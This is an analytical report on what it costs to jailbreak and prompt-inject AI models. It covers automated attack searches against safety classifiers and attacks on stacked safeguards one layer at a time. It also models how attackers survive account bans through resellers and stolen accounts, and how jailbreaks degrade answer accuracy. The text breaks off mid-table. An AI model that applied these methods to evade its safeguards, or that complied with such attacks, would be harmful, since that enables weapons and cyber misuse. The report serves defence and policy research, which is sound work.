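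Nasr and colleagues say they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. They gave the attacker plenty of computation, and argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors isn't secure in the cryptographic sense. But they recorded how many queries one of their attack programs needed. In it, one AI model proposes attacks, another rates how close each one came, and the search builds on the best of them for up to 800 queries. The table shows the results for seven prompt-injection defences on two models, with medians that cover only successful searches.

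| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
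| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

On Gemini, the two defences that work through the prompt raised the median by one query. PIGuard raised it the most, from 13 to 46, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%. Switching models made more difference than adding a defence, since GPT-5 Mini with no defence took more queries to break than Gemini with any of the seven.

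The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A designer who tested a new defence on that model with that attack would have reported a perfect score whether or not the defence worked.

The team also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, which attracted more than 500 people. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had a single run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. So by late 2025, a program could roughly match one dedicated contestant, but not the combined results of hundreds.

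### What $330 bought

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then attacked safeguards that companies use. Its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes a program that finds universal jailbreaks by learning only whether each message was blocked. The institute believes this is the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, against which 3,700 hours of human attempts had produced one full success. The program also beat the classifier that checks users' messages to OpenAI's GPT-5.

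| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | About $330 | About $210 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Average score on unseen questions | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average with further prompting | 68% | Not reported |
| Best in 50 attempts with further prompting | 80.4% | Not reported |

The questions were about biological misuse, and each answer was scored by checking it for specific technical details. Without the attack, the average score against Anthropic's classifiers was 0%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack's result would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty.

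Each query cost about a twentieth of a cent or less. A person sending one query a minute would need 11,000 hours to send 660,000, so no human tester could realistically have searched this way.

UK AISI notes that the method took months to develop, and that a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The $330 covers only one run by somebody who already has a working program. The table below estimates the other costs, assuming one person paid $100 an hour and taking "months" as three months and "several weeks" as four.

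| Stage | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Inventing the method | $50,000 |
| Rebuilding it with the inventors' help | $16,000 |
| Running it against one classifier | $210 to $330 |

An attacker who invented the method and used it once would pay about $50,330 for a jailbreak. The average would fall to $5,330 per jailbreak over ten runs and $830 over 100 runs. If a developer fixes a classifier, the attacker has to pay for another run but doesn't have to invent the method again. The institute warns that its method is general, so blocking a single jailbreak does not stop it. Both companies have since developed countermeasures aimed at the method itself, which have probably raised the price of a run.

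The institute also notes that its accounts were exempt from bans, and that a standard account would probably be closed after repeated flags. An ordinary attacker would therefore pay much more than the reported price. If only a tenth of the 660,000 queries counted toward a ban, and the developer closed each account after 50 such queries, the attacker would need 1,320 accounts. At $20 each, the accounts would cost $26,400, or 80 times as much as the queries.

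Finally, the institute notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may have less time and money and would struggle to build such a program. But running a finished program probably takes much less skill than building one, so this difficulty protects the classifiers only until working copies spread. For this reason, the institute withheld its code, its attack text and some details of the method.

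### Do layers multiply the cost?

The institute's program attacked only the classifiers. The team got past the model's own refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found, which it describes as much easier to develop. The effort needed to break both layers was therefore the sum of two searches, one of them small.

Developers who stack safeguards want each layer to multiply the number of tries an attacker needs. Suppose one message in 100 gets past each of two independent layers. An attacker who learns nothing from a failure has to beat both at once, which takes 10,000 tries on average. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a message can work on one at a time, which takes about 100 tries for each, or 200 in total. With a third such layer, the first attacker would need a million tries and the second would need 300.

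In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a layered system that blocked every request in a set of clearly harmful ones under an ordinary attack. When they attacked the layers in turn, 71% of the requests got through, and when they developed that attack on a similar system instead, 33% did. Developers can therefore make attacks harder by hiding which layer refused a request, though an attacker who practises on a good enough copy of the system can get around this.

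Serious hacking with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly argues that if each turn needs a separate jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of turns. Whether it does depends on whether the attacker can retry a blocked turn. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of getting through each of 100 turns. If one block ends the task, fewer than 1% of attempts will reach the end, and the attacker will need about 170 attempts on average to finish once. If the attacker can retry just the blocked turn, the task will take about 105 messages on average instead of 100.

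### Trying again and again

The simplest kind of automation is repetition. If every request had the same chance of success per try, the share still unanswered would shrink by a constant factor with each extra try. Real requests vary, and after many tries the ones left over are mostly those the model almost never answers. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out what this does to the overall success rate. After a large number of tries, k, the share of requests that have never succeeded is approximately

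C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

C is a constant, and ν depends on how many requests are close to the safest ones. μ matters most, and it depends on the safest requests. If the model refuses some requests almost every time, μ is zero and the last factor drops out. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of success on each try, μ is above zero and the unanswered share eventually falls rapidly toward zero.

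The table uses made-up values, with C = 1 and ν = 0.5.

| Tries | Share never answered if μ = 0 | If μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 29% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.0001% |

When μ is zero, cutting the unanswered share to a tenth takes 100 times as many tries, so an attacker who wants answers to nearly everything soon needs a very large number of them. Halder and colleagues found that a small Llama model followed this slow pattern until they added an attack to the prompt, which moved it toward the fast one. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the slow pattern even under attack. Good safety training may therefore make every later try less useful, as well as lowering the success rate on the first.

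An adaptive attacker changes its input based on the target's responses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had leading AI models attack one another in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds and could see the target's responses.

Much of that rise could come from the extra tries alone. The target had no memory of earlier rounds, so each round was a new try, and 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time. To measure what adaptation adds, researchers would have to compare these results with those from 15 rounds in which the attacker can't see the target's responses.

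Jain and colleagues' other results are harder to explain by repetition. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone. The targets also had quite different weaknesses. Attacks succeeded less often against Claude Opus 4.6 than against GPT-5.4 overall (8.3% versus 11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and only 7% against GPT-5.4. An attacker who can try several models on several targets will find the weak spots that an average success rate hides.

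### Do stronger models make skilled attacks cheap?

If AI models can do the work of an expert red-teamer, attackers no longer need to find an expert willing to help. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested this with 22 models whose safeguards the researchers had removed, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. An attacking model's success rate rose roughly linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

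But the targets improve as well. Success depended on the capability gap between attacker and target, and an attacker lost its advantage once the target became more capable. Four early Llama models resisted much better than their capability scores predicted. UK AISI compared capability and robustness using selected attacks from a public competition and found a much weaker relationship, so the pattern may depend on who is attacking and how.

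If the gap does matter, an attacker needs a strong model that won't refuse to help. Models that won't refuse are easy to get. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast that his team has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak an open-weight model. These models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, which gives the closed ones some protection against attackers who rely on open models. That protection is weakest for older closed models, because open models have had time to catch up with them.

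The researchers also used their results to predict how well human red-teamers will do. They represented a person by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and forecast that people will succeed less and less often as models improve. The forecast is doubtful because an exam score is a poor measure of skill at breaking safeguards, and people can use better tools as they appear.

AI may also reduce the cost of inventing attacks, which is the largest item in the estimate for UK AISI's method. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, although the agents had full access to the weights of the models they attacked.

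### Automated attacks in the hands of defenders

Developers can run the same kind of search before they release a model, with more computation than most attackers have. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained purely to attack other models. It learned by playing against a group of defending models that were also learning, so it had to keep finding new attacks as the old ones stopped working. The training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest runs of that kind, and OpenAI keeps the model internal.

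GPT-Red mainly finds prompt injections. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of test scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. An attacker who practises on a copy leaves few failed attempts to detect on the real system.

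OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. One class of attack had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against Sol 0.05% of the time. The company reports no loss of ordinary ability, so the model didn't become safer merely by refusing more. However, the 0.05% figure comes from the same program whose attacks were used to train Sol, so a different attacker might do much better. Even at 0.05%, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

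OpenAI spent more than 700,000 processor-hours searching for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million. The best jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks with all the safeguards on. After OpenAI added more protections, the figure for that jailbreak fell to 0%.

UK AISI's human testers did better than the automated search, finding universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. They expected to find more after OpenAI had dealt with those. Unlike outsiders, they could read the conversation monitor's reasoning and see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each message. Even so, an automated search costing over a million dollars had missed jailbreaks that a few experts with this access found within hours. A developer's own automated search, however large, is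 therefore weak evidence that no cheaper attack exists.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released after GPT-5.6, resists jailbreaks significantly better, including in longer conversations.

Gleave has worked on this kind of problem for a decade and for most of that time thought attackers would keep the advantage. He now thinks defenders can have it, at least where an attacker wants detailed harmful help over many turns. His main reason is that fooling image recognition software only requires changing one label, whereas getting useful help with a weapon requires the model to understand a harmful aim and keep working toward it for thousands of tokens without a monitor detecting it. Gleave adds that even a jailbroken model tends to state in its reasoning what harmful thing it is going to do, and another system can catch it there.

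Speed also helps the defender. Retraining the main model is slow and expensive, but developers can cheaply retrain a separate classifier once they discover a jailbreak. Gleave says his team needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models. He compares such a jailbreak to an undisclosed software flaw, which loses its value once someone uses it widely enough for others to notice.

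He qualifies this optimism by noting that a well-funded criminal group or a government could still break any current model, and that open-weight models remain easy to break. He adds that in cybersecurity, developers can't refuse everything suspicious without also refusing the people who defend networks. UK AISI's results on GPT-5.6 fit this point, since its testers needed only hours to break the model's safeguards in cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate requests look most alike.

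### Which gains lasted

The near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned lasted only until somebody designed an attack for the specific defence. A determined attacker could have done that on the day the defence was published, so most of these rates were never real gains.

Anthropic's classifiers held out against automated search for longer. About a year passed between the public challenge in February 2025 and the publication of an automated attack that beat them. They did not hold out that long against the most skilled people, since one participant in the challenge had already found a universal jailbreak by hand.

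Protection against ready-made attacks still held in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the 1,500 attacks that broke two rival models for under $300 each. Attackers also still need expertise, because somebody has to build the search program or spend weeks searching by hand. That need could disappear quickly if a working program leaked, because anyone who obtained it would pay only for queries and accounts and would not have to repeat the months of research.

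## Does the attacker pay once or at every use?

Some of the work and expense of a jailbreak comes only once, such as the months of research behind an automated search. The rest recurs with every request, closed account or patch. Developers can keep misuse difficult and expensive by making more of the work and expense recur, while attackers try to avoid repeating it by reusing and sharing jailbreaks, buying access from resellers and switching to models with weaker protection.

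### Reuse, sharing and transfer

Someone who has a universal jailbreak can apply it to a new question for little more than the price of a request. If they share it, people who couldn't have found it themselves can do the same. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans. If the reports are true, one skilled member can find jailbreaks and teach them to the whole group, and the effort of finding them, averaged per person, falls with everyone they train.

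A jailbreak may also work on several models. Of the 500 attacks that FAR.AI's expert assembled, 385 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have worked on both. None worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Ready-made attacks therefore seem to transfer easily between weakly guarded models, but not to the best-guarded ones. When an attack transfers, one developer's fix doesn't stop it from working on other developers' models.

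### What account bans add

The automated search that beat Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330 for 660,000 queries, but an attacker without the testers' exemption from bans would also have to replace closed accounts:

account cost = (queries × share flagged ÷ flags before a ban) × price per account

Suppose the developer flags half the queries and closes an account after 100 flags, and a new account costs $5. The search would produce 330,000 flags and use up 3,300 accounts. Those accounts would cost $16,500, which is 50 times as much as the queries. The table shows the account cost under other assumptions.

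| Flags before a ban | Accounts used | At $1 each | At $5 each | At $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33,000 | $33,000 | $165,000 | $3,300,000 |
| 100 | 3,300 | $3,300 | $16,500 | $330,000 |
| 1,000 | 330 | $330 | $1,650 | $33,000 |

Bans multiply the cost of the search by 2 with the loosest threshold and the cheapest accounts, and by 10,000 with the strictest threshold and the most expensive accounts.

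The flagged share and the thresholds are guesses, but there is some evidence on the price of an account. Okta, which sells login software, studied a reseller that collects cloud accounts with $100 of free credit and sells access to Claude through them at 5% to 15% of the official price. The reseller therefore takes in $5 to $15 per account and can only make a profit if accounts cost less than that, so a price of $5 is plausible.

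Bans hardly affect a skilled person working by hand. An expert who sends one message a minute for seven hours sends 420 messages. If the developer flags half of them, the expert needs three accounts, which cost $15.

Bans also add more to the cost of finding a jailbreak than to the cost of each use, because a working jailbreak gets requests past the classifier and so triggers few flags. Developers need another way to detect its use. UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts. Hundreds of thousands of related queries form such a pattern, and many people pasting in the same jailbreak may form one too. Sharing a jailbreak therefore lowers the cost per person but increases the risk of discovery.

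Batch-level monitoring can also end a search early. If the developer links the accounts and closes them all halfway through, the attacker has spent about $8,400 and may have no working jailbreak.

### Replacing closed accounts

The clearest evidence of how well bans work against someone with money comes from a different kind of abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, about six times as many as the search in the example would use up.

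These developers had large budgets, and many of their requests looked harmless on their own. An account that kept asking about weapons would probably be banned sooner. But the case shows that a well-funded group can get thousands of accounts, so bans alone won't stop it. Patterns across accounts were more useful to Anthropic, which traced each campaign to a company and detected MiniMax's while it was still running.

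Resellers also change who pays for a ban, because their customers buy requests or tokens and the reseller replaces the banned accounts. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, summarizes an investigation that found this market mostly in China. The reseller that Okta studied had 872 active users. At 5% to 15% of the official price, $330 worth of queries would cost $17 to $50. A reseller who lost 3,300 accounts to one customer would presumably raise the price or drop the customer, so this discount probably isn't available for a large automated search. It could be available to someone who already has a jailbreak and sets off few flags, though the reseller can read every prompt and may secretly supply a weaker model.

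Identity checks make accounts more expensive to replace. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government ID and a live selfie. If such checks raised the price of an account from $5 to $100, the 3,300 accounts would cost $330,000. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, and says it hasn't seen them in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. However, Okta sells passkey technology, and fraudsters may prefer services that don't require passkeys.

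Neither check stops someone from taking over an account whose owner has already passed it. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes data stolen from 5,871 infected computers, including thousands of valid login tokens for technology and AI companies. One victim of this kind of theft received a bill for $25,000. Stolen accounts also make it harder to trace misuse to the person responsible.

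### How long a jailbreak lasts

A patch forces an attacker who wants continued access to search again. The sooner it arrives, the fewer uses share the cost of the search:

cost per use = F ÷ (uses per day × days until the patch) + c

F is the search cost and c is the cost per use. In the table, each user sends 100 requests a day at 5 cents each. The search costs $330 without bans and $16,830 with them.

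| Days until the patch | One user, no bans | One user, with bans | 100 users sharing, with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.35 | $168.35 | $1.73 |
| 7 | $0.52 | $24.09 | $0.29 |
| 30 | $0.16 | $5.66 | $0.11 |
| 365 | $0.06 | $0.51 | $0.05 |

For one user who faces bans, patching after a day instead of a month makes each use about 30 times as expensive. But 100 people who share a jailbreak for one day pay less per use than one person who keeps it for a month. Fast patching is therefore much more effective when the jailbreak hasn't spread. Whether these costs deter an attacker seeking profit depends on what each use is worth, as in the break-even condition.

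If every new search costs as much as the last, monthly patches raise the cost of year-round access to about $200,000, and weekly patches to about $875,000. An attacker who needs 50 answers and can collect them in an afternoon pays for only one search, however quickly the developer reacts. Shen's team found that small changes in wording can revive an old prompt, so a new search may also cost less than the last.

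There is little public evidence of how quickly developers patch jailbreaks. Anthropic had its classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique ready by 30 June 2026, less than three weeks after the export controls. The case was unusual because the model was offline and, according to CNAS, the US government had acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

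Anthropic has since promised a faster response to the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cause devastating damage to power grids. It says it will start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock.

By contrast, SpaceXAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply when he reported a universal jailbreak in October 2025. His report included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. In the article he and Gleave published ten months later, they don't say whether the jailbreak still worked.

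How quickly a developer can patch a jailbreak also depends on the jailbreak. Google argues that addressing jailbreaks requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, but both views can be right about different jailbreaks. Anthropic's severity scale accounts for this difference by letting assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to protect.

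### Switching to a less guarded model

An attacker who finds one model too hard to jailbreak can try another. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) compares six models in a study for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. In September 2026, the researchers gave each model 1,849 single-message prompts written by people, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

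The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the two with the lowest rates were under 1%. The 44% probably understates how much the open model would help a determined attacker, who could rephrase a refused request or remove the model's refusal training. But a violation on this test doesn't mean a successful intrusion, and the rates don't show whether the open model's attack code was as good as what the best closed models could write.

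The gap between providers already existed in 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that participants in a contest that year often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though skilled participants could usually break them within about a day. FAR.AI's prices show a similar gap between closed models.

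Attackers appear to be using the alternatives. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November 2026 of "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It said attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Open models let attackers avoid the safeguards of closed ones, and resellers let them use closed models without opening their own accounts.

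The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Criminals don't need the most capable model for this kind of crime, so making that model harder to jailbreak probably prevents few attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is consistent with this. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of a competitor copying Claude's abilities, none involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models. The stronger safeguards may have kept criminals away, but Fable had been continuously available only since July, and weaker Claude models may have been good enough for them. Anthropic also can't count misuse it didn't detect.

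Switching models matters less when only the best model can do what the attacker needs. The relevant attack cost is the lowest among all the models that can do it, including those that require no jailbreak. In the Fable 5 incident, Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained, so an attacker who wanted that demonstration had no reason to jailbreak Fable.

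Anthropic illustrates the same point with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw before anyone else did, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A safeguard that is hard to break can therefore lose value even if nobody breaks it, once other tools provide the same capability.

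### Reporting jailbreaks

Developers can fix a jailbreak sooner if the person who finds it tells them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the system for reporting jailbreaks is broken. They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders a concrete way to report jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. Researchers must first be accepted into a bounty program and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the company then grades their reports by criteria they can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programs they have. Google relies on feedback tools in its products, which offer no way to describe the method and no guarantee of a response.

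The nondisclosure agreements can also keep a jailbreak working on other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. If three developers each need 30 days to fix it, and each learns of it only after the previous one has finished, the jailbreak works on at least one model for 90 days instead of the 30 it would last if all three learned of it on the same day.

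Anthropic's agreement for weapons-related jailbreaks has no end date and covers even those it has already fixed. By contrast, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the disclosure window for serious software flaws from 90 days to 30 and sets it at 45 days for the rest. One reason for more caution with jailbreaks is that a published method may help attackers develop a new version or break another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

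Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already comes close to this, although it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, agree on a time to publish, and tell other affected companies.

Paying researchers for jailbreaks matters because criminals may offer money too. A bounty is a fixed sum, but a seller earns more with each buyer. Selling a jailbreak to 100 buyers at $500 each could earn $50,000, which is more than a top prize of $35,000. Most researchers would presumably refuse to sell to criminals, but one seller could supply all 100 buyers.

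Companies do pay for some other kinds of testing. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored a Gray Swan prompt injection contest with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models, because the work has become more technical. Difficult reporting conditions could discourage some of those who remain.

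Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each developer takes to fix a problem. They would model it on CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but the tool depends on developers' cooperation.

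Anyone can check companies' published policies to test the claim that most of them have no suitable reporting channel. The claim that companies understate the severity of jailbreaks has weaker support, mainly the companies' incentives and the two writers' own dealings with them. Gleave leads an organization that tests models for developers and governments, so he has an interest in how this work is organized.

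### Costs to legitimate users

Stricter bans and monitoring also affect innocent users. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. At that rate, a customer who sends 10,000 harmless requests a month would be flagged about five times a month. If the developer never erased old flags and closed accounts after 10, this customer would lose access after about two months. With a threshold of 100, it would take about 20 months.

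Security professionals would reach either threshold much sooner. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing and bug bounty work, even by authorized testers. Oathout and colleagues point out that when a model refuses security professionals, they lose its help, while attackers switch to a more permissive model. Researchers who look for jailbreaks also risk losing their accounts because asking for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and legal protections for security research may not clearly cover them.

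Batch-level monitoring is also difficult because serious attackers are rare. Suppose 10 accounts in a million belong to such attackers, and a monitor catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 1,000 honest accounts, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts will belong to attackers. Automatic bans would mostly punish honest users, and human review would mean reading many private conversations.

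Some business customers want the AI provider to keep none of their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This reduces the conflict between privacy and security, but investigators who learn of a new jailbreak still can't check who has already used it, because the provider has no old conversations to search.

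A patient attacker may also stay below the limits. If flags expire after a month, an attacker with one account who stays under 100 a month would need about 278 years to complete the automated search in the example. The expert whose seven hours of work set off 210 flags would need only a little over two months. Slow, small-scale work also gives batch-level monitoring much less of a pattern to detect, so these defences are weakest against the few people who can find a jailbreak by hand.

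## Do hard-won jailbreaks give worse answers?

Someone who has found a jailbreak and avoided a ban may still get a wrong answer. Many jailbreaks make the model decode a message, play a role or read irrelevant text before it reaches the question, and this extra work can cause mistakes. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. If the jailbreaks that took the most effort also caused the most mistakes, safeguards would protect people even after an attack succeeded. FAR.AI's prices do not account for the jailbreak tax because its graders did not check whether answers were correct.

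### Questions with known answers

Measuring how much a jailbreak worsens weapon instructions is hard. Few people can judge whether such instructions would work, and testers also need to know how well the model would have answered without the jailbreak. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using questions with known answers: 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 grade-school math problems and some competition mathematics.

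Models normally answer these questions, so the team first had to make them refuse. It told some models not to discuss the subject and trained others on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reworded the math problems to mention things like bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's own safety training. Odd wording might cause mistakes by itself, so the team also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

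The tax compares accuracy with and without the jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (B − J) ÷ B

B is the share of questions the original model gets right, before the team makes it refuse. J is the share it gets right under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. Under a jailbreak, it answers 50 of the 100 and gets 30 right. B is 80% and J is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, so the tax is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%. The 50 refusals lower the attack success rate but don't affect the tax.

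Lucky guesses make the tax look smaller on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that answers at random still gets about 25% right. If it scored 80% before the jailbreak, its tax would be only 69%, even though its answers had become worthless.

### From almost nothing to 92%

The study covered eight kinds of attack and four models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Llama 3.1). Retraining a model to stop refusing and filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions both reduced accuracy only slightly. The most damaging attack used another AI model to keep rewriting a request until the target complied. On the medium-sized Llama, it cut accuracy on grade-school math by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%, close to the largest loss in the study, which was 92%.

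An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer the reworded problems over 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%. The wrong answers could also look convincing. In one problem about traffickers' pay, a jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail but misapplied some of the raises and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

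Nikolić and colleagues expected that the jailbreak tax might be lower for more capable models, but it was about as high on the largest Llama model as on the smaller ones. It also didn't clearly rise with the difficulty of the math problems.

### More capable models lose less

Zhu, Wang, Bao and Wei of Anthropic reached a different conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested their 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice biology tests that range from recalling facts to planning laboratory procedures. For each combination of jailbreak, model and test, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would.

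The table shows scores on the science test GPQA Diamond and the average loss across all five tests.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, no jailbreak | GPQA Diamond, average jailbreak | Average loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 8% |

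Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking comes from one test, on planning DNA cloning, where its score fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four tests, it lost an average of 3.5%. The cloning result is the least certain, because the published scores are consistent with a test of only 33 questions, in which case 97.0% would mean a single mistake.

Even when jailbroken, this model beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. An attacker who can jailbreak the strongest model may therefore get better answers from it than from a weaker model that answers freely.

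Stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, partly because they are better at decoding ciphers, which most of the jailbreaks use. In transcripts from three models, accuracy correlated strongly with success at decoding (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

Jailbreaks that added more tokens reduced accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.69 between tokens added and accuracy lost. Unusual text made no clear difference after controlling for length. So one kind of prompt complexity, length, does seem to give attackers worse answers, though the effect shrinks as models improve.

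The two studies may disagree about the effect of model capability because they cover different ranges of it. On the biosecurity questions, the largest Llama scored 82.8% without a jailbreak, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the newer study, scored 82.2%. The tax may start to fall only above that level. The studies also used different attacks. A capable model can learn to read a cipher, but it can't restore a detail that another model dropped while rewriting the question.

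### Accuracy under the attacks that work

An average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to real attacks, because an attacker would choose a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards and does little damage to the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues made this point when they tested two attacks of the kind that had beaten Anthropic's original classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond. One attack cut this to 49% and the other to 32.3%, not far above guessing. The team found the difference worrying because it suggested that attackers could develop methods that reduce accuracy even less.

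One such method already existed when Zhu and colleagues used 25 harmful biology prompts to test which jailbreaks got past the classifier that guards Anthropic's newer models.

| Attack | Share that got past the classifier | Accuracy lost |
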